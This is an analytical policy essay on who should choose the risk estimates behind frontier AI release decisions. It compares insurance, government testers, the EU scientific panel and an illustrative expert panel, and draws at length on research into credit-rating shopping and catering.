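Liability is the other usual answer, since verifiers have more reason to be careful if they might have to pay for their mistakes. But the FRONTIER Act largely removes this threat. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury, and the injured person would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, caused it. The immunity probably exists because few organisations would take on the work if one error could bankrupt them. However, it leaves loss of the licence and damage to the verifier's reputation as the main penalties for a bad estimate.

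A more direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign the verifier. AI Frontiers prefers bringing in a private party that would lose money if it got the risk wrong.

### How insurance could produce a risk estimate

The idea is much older than AI. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes Philadelphia in the 1700s, where people packed wooden houses tightly together and didn't bear the full cost of their carelessness when fires spread. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company there in 1752. It paid for losses, but it also encouraged building in brick and helped spread better ways of preventing fires.

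An AI insurer could do something similar. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover for a year, and an insurer estimates a 0.5% chance of a disaster that uses up the whole policy. The expected payout is $50 million, so the insurer might charge $60 million. If the true chance is 2%, the expected payout is $200 million, and the insurer loses $140 million a year on average. A verifier paid a fixed fee would not lose money by making the same mistake.

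The insurer therefore has a reason to demand information, hire its own testers and offer a discount for better safeguards. If the developer could lower the chance of a payout from 2% to 1%, the expected payout would fall by $100 million. The insurer could pass some of that saving on to the developer, which would give the developer's finance department a reason to support the safety team.

But an insurer pays only what the developer would legally owe, which may be much less than the harm, and sets its premium accordingly. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If courts would not hold a developer responsible when a terrorist used its model, the insurer could charge almost nothing for that danger, however likely it was.

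### When the losses exceed the insurer's capital

In the example above, the insurer could pay $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of capital would go bankrupt after the disaster and leave most of the claims unpaid. The table shows the average yearly profit, before running costs, for each kind of insurer at the same $60 million premium.

| True yearly chance of disaster | Insurer that can pay $10 billion | Insurer with $1 billion |
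|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10 million profit | $55 million profit |
| 2% | $140 million loss | $39 million profit |
| 6% | $540 million loss | $4 million loss |

The small insurer can underestimate the risk fourfold and still make money on average. It loses money on average only when the true chance is above about 5.7%, compared with 0.6% for the insurer that can pay in full. So it has little reason to spend money finding out whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, and it could undercut a more careful rival.

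Insurance regulators try to prevent this by making insurers hold enough capital for the risks they take on. For AI catastrophes, someone would first have to estimate the risk to decide how much capital is enough, so the question of whose estimate to use would remain.

The policy's limit causes a further problem, even when the insurer can pay it in full. An insurer that sells a $10 billion policy still needs to know how likely a disaster is, but it pays the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $1 trillion. It would therefore offer no discount for a safeguard that only made the worst disasters smaller, although those are the disasters the public would most want to limit.

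Some losses are too large for anyone to insure. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers of large models fees based on their risk. The government would then set the incentives directly instead of relying on private insurers. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. A fee could still discourage developers from running that risk, but the government would need a risk estimate to set it, and developers would have an incentive to argue for a low one.

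### Missing data and the cheapest insurer

Insurers normally estimate risk from past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how the customers govern them or whether the promised controls exist. The cyberattack insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed good ways to verify customers' security.

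Even if a law gave insurers the access to developers that they lack, they would have no history of losses and would have to rely on expert opinion like everyone else. The insurer would decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. This is better than letting the developer decide, because the insurer would lose money if the estimate were too low. But that loss might take years to occur. If the true chance of a claim is 2% a year, an insurer that assumes 0.5% has an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The executives who set the price could collect their bonuses and retire before the insurer lost any money from the mistake.

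Uncertainty may also make insurers too cautious. An insurer that can't tell whether a risk is 0.5% or 2% might charge as if it were 5%, or refuse to sell coverage. If insurance is compulsory and nobody will sell it, the rule becomes a ban on release. Some people would welcome that, but legislators should decide on a ban openly rather than pass one by accident.

Insurers could also have to pay for all their mistakes at once. A company that insures 10,000 houses in different cities can expect only a few to burn in any year. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the same method of attack may work on several of their models, so insuring all of them would spread the risk much less than insuring the same number of houses in different cities.

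Developers could also shop among insurers. Suppose five insurers each hold one of the five estimates from the invented case. For $10 billion of cover, their expected payouts are $1 million, $2 million, $5 million, $20 million and $200 million. If each charges slightly more than its expected payout, the developer will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, 0.01%.

Shopping for an insurer differs from shopping for a verifier because the cheapest insurer must pay claims with its own money if its risk estimate is too low. An experienced insurer knows that underbidding four rivals suggests it has missed something, so it will add a margin to its price or ask more questions. This works well when the insurer has plenty of capital and claims are frequent. But claims for AI catastrophes are rare, and insurers may lack the capital to cover them.

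AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers address the shortage of capital by issuing catastrophe bonds, with the investors' money held in a separate fund as collateral. Investors would earn a payment similar to an insurance premium in normal years, but if a defined AI disaster occurred, the collateral would go towards the losses. The investors could not default, because they would have already paid. If they could trade the bonds, the price would also provide a continuously updated risk estimate from people the developer had not chosen. The price would be a poor guide to the risk of outcomes that nobody survives, because investors could not benefit from having priced that risk correctly.

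People who want to require insurance may have interests of their own, because a mandate would create customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for example, gives a contact address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, though the paper states that the company did not fund the research. Such interests are a reason to put the same questions to insurers as to developers, though they don't make the case for insurance wrong.

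### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for compulsory insurance against rare disasters. American nuclear operators must buy liability cover from private insurers, who sell it through a joint pool. If an accident costs more than the pool covers, every operator in the country owes a share of the rest, up to a limit. The law protects operators from liability above that limit, and Congress would decide on further compensation.

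The pool mostly prevents operators from shopping around among insurers. The shared payments also give each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others. An AI version might make Anthropic and OpenAI less tolerant of each other's risks, because each would help pay for a disaster the other caused. But a single pool gives up the competition that was supposed to keep private standards current. If its experts were too optimistic, there would be no rival insurer to charge more.

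The limit on nuclear liability also leaves the public to bear the largest losses, as a limit on AI liability would. Nuclear insurers have an easier job than AI insurers because reactors have run for decades and change slowly, so engineers can study component failures and near misses, whereas AI models change within months.

The decision to let a nuclear reactor operate belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, and not to insurers. An operator cannot make up for an unsafe design by paying a higher premium.

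## Giving the choice to a public body

A public agency licenses reactors partly because most of the people an accident would harm have no say in how the operator runs the plant. Supporters of public oversight make the same argument about AI. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls the most serious dangers "risks to all of us" and says companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. It points out that food and drug makers are not the sole judges of their own products.

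Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set the tolerance limit. But a publicly set limit does little to constrain a developer that still chooses which estimates to compare with it, since leaving out one person's estimate can be enough to bring a model under the limit.

A public authority could take over the estimates in three ways. Government staff could produce their own, a regulator could appoint assessors and pay them from a levy on developers, or a standing panel of experts could supply all the estimates. Governments already test models, and the European Union has a panel of experts. But there appears to be no published proposal for an independent body to choose the probability estimates behind a release decision. Existing proposals cover who tests models, who audits developers and who sets the limits.

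### Government evaluators

The United States and Britain each set up a government institute for testing AI models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. Both have relied on developers agreeing to give them access.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such tests mainly measure what a model can do. To turn the results into a risk estimate, someone also has to judge how many people would try to misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them.

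In August the White House presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies with a broader framework for vetting models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as voluntary and reports that smaller developers were unhappy. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It makes sense to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. Without seeing the procedure, the public can't tell what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

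Under these voluntary arrangements, the developer still makes all five choices for the estimate behind its release decision. CAISI makes the same five choices, but only for its own evaluation. The developer has no legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, although it might find a request from the White House hard to refuse.

OpenAI wants a compulsory system. In June it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and acknowledged that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" today.

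According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block it. The developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the check would therefore be limited by CAISI's staffing, and a developer that wanted a weak check could lobby for a small CAISI budget without opposing evaluation.

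Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would give the government the power to block public releases, and also internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that his five principles for legislation include "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". Developers would still write their own risk assessments whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally.

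An agency with this power would have at least two assessments of the risk, the developer's and the tester's, and would need a way to choose between them. It would also need to define what harm justifies blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

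Congress may not pass any of this soon. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed.

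Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced AI models. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

| Arrangement | Must the developer take part? | Who evaluates the model? | Can the government stop a release? |
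|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | No | CAISI | Not under the agreements |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | CAISI, alongside private assessors | No |
| Amodei's principles | Yes | Government agencies or testers they license | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission asks | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | Yes |

### Letting a regulator assign the assessor

If Amodei's licensed testers competed for developers' business, a developer could shop for a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers itself. One plan for credit ratings would have had a public board assign the rating agencies in a similar way. The regulator could pay the testers from a levy on all large developers. If those developers together earned $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million a year. The amount each developer paid would not depend on the risk its tester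 reported.

In the earlier example of five verifiers, three would pass the model, so a developer that picks its own verifier is sure of a pass. If the regulator draws one by lot instead, the chance of a pass is 60%. The chance falls to 30% if the regulator draws two and uses the higher estimate, and to 10% if it draws three and uses the highest.

A lottery is still a crude way to decide, because two equally dangerous models could get opposite verdicts if one developer drew a more worried assessor. Developers and the public could fairly object.

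In this version, the regulator would choose whom to ask, and could also write the question and set the rule for combining answers. The assessor would decide which of its own experts' answers to challenge. The levy would not make the verdict binding, so the law would have to do that separately.

The companies' own proposals leave more of the choice open. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that each developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would leave the hiring to the developer. Lehane wants federal standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. These would determine which assessors are eligible without settling which one is hired.

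Private assessors may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster than building a private industry to do it. A levy could pay for government assessment too.

### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel that advises on enforcement of the EU's AI Act is the closest existing body to a standing pool of experts. Its 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

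The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing the panel's members. The Commission selects them from people who answer a public call. It must take one to three people from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if qualified people apply, which reserves 30 of the 60 seats by nationality. At most 12 members can come from the rest of the world, including the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The selection criteria require a range of expertise, but not a range of opinion about how dangerous AI is.

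Members can't work for an AI provider during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare any other interests that might compromise them, including those of close relatives. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers. A member who owned shares in a developer would have to declare them, but the final wording doesn't clearly exclude that person.

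The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand information, evaluate the model and request changes. Issuing an alert requires the support of a majority of the members, or 31 out of 60. A third of the members can back a request for information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse to pass the request on.

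The secrecy rules make an alert even harder. Confidential material from such a request goes only to the member leading the task and the contributors, normally two people. So at least 28 of the 31 members needed for an alert would have to vote without seeing it.

The Commission also keeps much control over the panel. It appoints the Chair on the members' recommendation, assigns people to tasks, helps run the secretariat and decides who gets another term. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they would be unpaid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. These powers may not matter while the Commission wants to hear about risks, but they would if a warning were politically awkward.

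The panel has had little time to use its powers. It first met in person on November 23, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has meanwhile been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Commission makes the first of the five choices, whom to ask. It shares the second with the panel, which can answer the AI Office's questions or start an alert itself. The panel's members discuss the evidence and combine their views on an alert by majority vote. Their opinions become public unless publishing them would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. But the rules don't require the panel to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before a release. The panel's view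 doesn't bind the developer, and only the Commission can act on it.

### How a standing panel could supply the estimates

The following design is an illustration, since no published proposal sets one out.

1. A public body appoints 15 members from candidates whom scientific academies nominate. Each serves one five-year term, and three seats come up every year. Members may not hold shares in a developer or work for one, either during their term or for two years afterwards.
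2. Before seeing any model, the panel fixes one question for all developers. It might ask how likely it is that a model, released with its planned safeguards, will contribute within a year to an event that kills more than 1,000 people.
3. The developer gives the panel its full risk report, and government testers and outside assessors add their findings. The secretariat holds back the developer's own estimate so that it doesn't influence the members' first answers.
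4. Each member gives an estimate and reasons in private. The members then read one another's reasons without names, see the developer's estimate and may revise their answers. If the secretariat questions the highest answers, it must question the lowest ones too.
5. The panel publishes every estimate without names, along with the median and the reasons it can safely disclose. The developer's estimate appears on a separate line, labelled as such, and doesn't count towards the median.
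6. The law says in advance what follows. For example, the release may go ahead if the median is below the tolerance limit and no more than three members are above it. Otherwise the regulator decides within 30 days and explains its decision in writing.

If the tolerance limit were 0.1%, the published estimates might range from 0.01% to 2%, with a median of 0.06% and four members' estimates above the limit. The developer's own estimate might be 0.02%. The median would pass, but the regulator would have to decide because four members' estimates were above the limit.

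All five choices would move to the panel and the law that created it. The developer could still contribute what it knows, and readers could see how far its estimate was from everyone else's. Questioning low answers as well as high ones would avoid the lopsided follow-ups in Anthropic's staff survey. Only the last step would make the panel's estimates binding on the developer, so a legislature that wanted advisory estimates could leave that step out.

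### Who would control the panel

A government that dislikes a panel's estimates can replace its members, as the US health secretary did with an entire vaccine committee in 2025. Politics can affect AI testing too. The Trump administration renegotiated CAISI's recent agreements, which began under Joe Biden, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Governments also have secondary interests. A government that fears losing a technological race with China, or wants economic growth before an election, may prefer a low risk estimate.

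Staggered terms would slow a political takeover of the panel. With three of the 15 seats opening each year, a new government couldn't appoint a majority until its third year. Legislators could still abolish the panel, but they would have to do it openly. A public body is also meant to be open to some political influence, because voters can remove a government that tolerates too much risk but can't remove a developer's chief executive.

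Whoever appoints the members could also choose people because they are alarmed or complacent. Suppose a panel has eight skeptics and seven concerned members, and each member's estimate is their group's final median from the 2023 debates, which was 0.12% for skeptics and 20% for the concerned group. The panel's median is 0.12%, but it rises to 20% if one concerned person replaces one skeptic.

No appointment rule can fully solve this problem, because nobody knows the right mix of members. Publishing every estimate helps a lot, though. Readers would see a nearly even split between 0.12% and 20% in both cases, and could tell that the median depended on a single seat.

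Experts in a small field often know each other, too. The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists five members of the EU panel, including its Chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who work or have worked at the same Cambridge research centre. They may disagree about AI risk, and five of the panel's 60 members can't outvote the rest. But a panel of 15 could easily draw a third of its members from one professional circle, so the public should be able to see these connections.

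### Expertise, delay and leaks

Developers know their models better than any official does, and can usually pay more to hire people who understand them. Critics have already faulted the European Commission for the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

A panel can judge a developer's evidence without having the same expertise as the developer's engineers. METR's review of the Anthropic survey showed that a small team can find serious gaps in a developer's argument once it has the documents. Governments also have knowledge that developers lack, such as intelligence about which groups are trying to obtain biological weapons. Lack of expertise is a stronger objection when the panel has to rely on whatever the developer chooses to send.

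Delay could be a bigger problem. If five developers each released four important models a year, the panel would have to finish an assessment about every two and a half weeks. It could reduce its workload by assessing only models that are significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but someone would have to decide which models those are.

The law also has to specify what happens when the panel misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, as under OpenAI's plan, it gains by answering the panel's questions slowly. If the release has to wait, a short-staffed panel could delay a useful model for months. Pausing the deadline while the panel waits for the developer's answers would remove the reward for stalling, but it wouldn't fix a staff shortage.

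Each extra reader of a confidential risk report could leak it, and foreign spies would have good reason to target the panel. But Anthropic already shows its full reports to at least 200 employees, so 15 more readers in a secure room would add fairly little risk. The panel could safely publish the estimates, because nobody could learn how to make a weapon from a figure such as 0.2%, but it would probably have to withhold some of the reasons behind them.

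### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees. Large companies can also use regulation against smaller rivals by asking for rules those rivals can't afford to follow.

The concern that developers could influence public oversight for their own benefit has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a rule that slowed everyone down could protect its lead. According to The Star, the White House was discussing in May a working group of officials and technology executives to examine how the government might review new models. Executives in such a group could influence how the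 government reviews their own companies' models.

Other parts of the companies' proposals fit the charge less well. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, and to exempt startups. That would spare small rivals at first, although a startup that caught up would face the full cost of complying. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei asking Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep developers liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. A company that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

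Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei's power, but his worry is that the industry will end up policing itself. It already does so with risk estimates, because developers choose their own and don't need to capture a regulator. The danger of capture is a good reason to keep developers from nominating the panel's members or writing its question, so it is a poor reason to leave both jobs with them.

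## Credit ratings: does the client who picks the assessor get a softer verdict?

AI developers haven't worked with outside assessors long enough for us to know whether the assessors they pick are lenient with them. Bond issuers have picked and paid their own rating agencies for about fifty years, and economists have studied the results in detail.

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually wants a credit rating, an agency's judgment of how likely the company is to repay. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for bonds in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. A better rating lowers the interest the company has to pay. Regulators also let banks and insurers set aside less capital for highly rated bonds, and they forbid some investors to buy anything below BBB, the bottom of "investment grade". That threshold works much like an AI developer's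 tolerance limit, so a company just below it has a lot to gain from a slightly better rating.

### How issuers came to pay

Rating agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings. Becker and Milbourn explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that this worked only if the agencies could stop subscribers from passing the ratings on. The agencies stopped relying on investor fees in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying spread. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974.

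Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a bond pays for its rating and anyone can read it for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500. At the maximum rate, rating a $500 million bond cost about $212,000.

The issuer-pays model gives small investors the same ratings as large ones and lets agencies draw on confidential information, which they consider only when the issuer pays. But agencies now earn their income from companies that want high ratings, while investors, who want accurate ratings, pay nothing for them.

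### Shading and shopping

An issuer can end up with a flattering rating in two ways. The agency may inflate its rating to win the business (catering), or the issuer may ask several agencies and publish only the best rating (ratings shopping). Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled both in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value, and when a damaged reputation would cost the agency less.

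Shopping can produce a biased rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose the true chance that a bond defaults is 5%, and the agencies' unbiased estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the lowest estimate, the published figure will average about 4.15%. The table shows how this figure falls as the issuer asks more agencies, and how it changes if the estimates are much closer together.

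| Agencies asked | Average lowest estimate, standard deviation of 1 point | Average lowest estimate, standard deviation of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 2 | 4.44% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.15% | 4.92% |
| 5 | 3.84% | 4.88% |
| 10 | 3.46% | 4.85% |

The effect on a pass-or-fail rule is larger. If a fund may buy only bonds with an estimated default risk below 4%, a single honest agency would wrongly pass this bond 16% of the time. An issuer that can ask three agencies would get at least one pass 40% of the time, rising to 58% with five agencies.

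The right-hand column of the table shows why ratings shopping could have little effect for decades. If the agencies nearly agree, an issuer gains little by approaching several of them. Skreta and Veldkamp, two economists who modelled the problem in 2009, argued that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without much visible ratings inflation, and that this changed when the assets grew more complex. Complex assets are harder to judge, so honest estimates vary more and the most favourable one becomes more misleading.

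By this standard, AI risk is an extreme case. In the invented pool of five risk estimates, one standard deviation is roughly a factor of eight, so the lowest of three honest estimates would typically be about a sixth of a single one, and the lowest of five about an eleventh. In the bond example, asking three agencies lowered the figure by only 17%.

In theory, investors can correct for shopping fairly easily. An investor who knows that the issuer asked three agencies can add about 0.85 points to the published figure and get back to 5%. The issuer therefore gains only if it can hide how many agencies it asked, which it often could before the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, explain that a bank selling a complex security could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the unwelcome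 rating secret. Knowing the number of agencies helps much less against catering, because the unpublished ratings may also be too favourable.

### What happened when S&P switched

S&P started charging issuers in 1974, four years after Moody's did. Because the two agencies often rated the same bonds, the change comes close to a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978 in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

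The comparison rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that companies became safer in 1974, because Moody's ratings of the same bonds should then have gone up as well. S&P also raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was weaker and the issuer had more need of a better rating.

The average increase was only about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues calculated that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

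Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before. It may also have learned more about companies once they became its clients. But better information would probably have lowered some ratings and raised others, and it doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only for the bonds with the largest conflict of interest. This is good evidence that being paid by clients made S&P somewhat more lenient, even in a simple market with only two large agencies.

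### What happened when Fitch grew

Many politicians and regulators thought more competition would solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare ratings across industries.

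Where Fitch's share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. The ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as higher-rated companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

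Shopping for ratings could not explain this, because S&P and Moody's had a policy of rating essentially every corporate bond publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. A company therefore could not keep a bad rating from either agency from being published. Becker and Milbourn concluded that the two agencies had probably let their standards slip because a good reputation was worth less to them once they had to share the market.

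They also checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict. Ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults as well there as elsewhere, which counts against that explanation. But Fitch did not pick its industries at random, and something else about them could have affected the ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question for that reason in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. The evidence that competition made ratings worse is therefore weaker than the evidence from S&P's switch, where each bond had its own benchmark.

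The effect of competition may also depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Stronger pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

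### Mortgage securities and the 2008 crisis

The worst failures came in a newer and much more complicated market. In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans into securities, then pooled many of those securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is divided into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and reach the top one last, so the top tranche can earn an AAA rating even if the pool contains plenty of risky debt. The more of the pool the agency rates AAA, the less there is beneath it to absorb losses, and the more the bank can usually sell the CDO for.

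Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data on 916 CDOs from one of the leading agencies to compare the AAA share that the agency's own model supported with the share the agency approved. In the paper's 2009 version, they reported that the approved share was on average 12.1 percentage points larger, and that 84% of the adjustments were upward.

The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs with the lowest model results. For the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. On a $100 million pool, this cut the cushion below the AAA portion from about $57 million to $31 million. For the fifth with the highest results, the average adjustment was close to zero.

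The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been adding useful knowledge, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others. An analyst may have good reasons to overrule a model, for example if it ignores the skill of the people managing the pool, but neither the managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments.

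The agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default limit for AA, the next category down. Taking both problems together, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. That gap is far bigger than the one in the 1970s, which was a fifth of a category.

These findings could still reflect one agency's sincere optimism. To look for a more specific sign of catering, Griffin and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's assumptions about the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how likely the debts were to default together differed by 57%, but the two agencies nearly always agreed on the rating.

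Moody's and S&P reached agreement largely by moving towards the more lenient assessment. When Moody's model supported an AAA share 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically adjusted its own result upwards by 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's adjusted its result by 3.5%. The agency that had originally judged a pool riskier tended to downgrade it further later, which suggests that its analysts had set aside justified concerns.

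Former managers at Moody's described the pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to explain the crisis. Eric Kolchinsky said that while he ran the team that rated these CDOs, he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Another former manager, Gary Witt, said that banks readily threatened to drop an agency if they didn't get their way.

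Economists disagree about how much simple shopping contributed. If issuers mainly shopped among honest agencies, a security with only one rating should do worse than one with several, because the other agencies had presumably turned it down. Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, using downgrades up to January 2008. Griffin and colleagues, whose data included the later, larger waves of downgrades, found the opposite. AAA tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P did worse than those with only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating.

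In the later data, catering looks like a bigger problem for CDOs than ratings shopping. But Griffin and colleagues point out that the two are hard to separate, because an agency has little reason to cater to a client who can't go elsewhere.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings and the drive for market share, but also faulty computer models, too few staff and a lack of public oversight. House prices also fell across the whole country, which few people had expected, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the downgrades to issuers paying for their ratings. The comparisons between the agencies' ratings and their own models are better evidence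 of the effect of those payments, because both the model results and the agencies' adjustments to them came before the crash.

### How far reputation protects a rating

Rating agencies have always answered the charge that clients buy good ratings by arguing that nobody would pay for a rating investors no longer believed. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said that in his business "reputational capital is more important" than revenue.

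A hypothetical example shows when the risk of scandal deters an agency from inflating a rating. An undeserved AAA would bring the agency an extra $1 million in fees but carry a 10% chance of a scandal that ends its business. If the agency expects $20 million in future profits, the expected loss is $2 million, so it should refuse. If a new rival cuts those future profits to $8 million, the expected loss is only $0.8 million, and the undeserved rating becomes profitable. Even with $20 million in future profits, the rating would be profitable if the chance of scandal fell below 5% or the extra fees rose above $2 million.

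Concern for reputation seems to have limited bias fairly well in ratings of ordinary corporate bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison, covering 1997 to 2002, which found that this concern outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P. Investors could read a company's accounts for themselves, and companies default often enough for inaccurate ratings to be noticed. Even so, S&P's switch to charging issuers and the growth of Fitch suggest that reputation did not fully protect these ratings.

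Concern for their reputations did not keep the rating agencies strict on mortgage securities, where nearly all the conditions favored leniency. The fees were large and growing quickly. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three main agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products. These products were too new to have a record of defaults, and many buyers relied on the rating without looking further. When a boom is likely to end, a quick profit also becomes more attractive than a good reputation ten years later.

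Some economists think critics of the issuer-pays model go too far. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the model by pointing out that the agencies ranked securities in the right order, with higher-rated ones defaulting less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among mortgage securities and CDOs.

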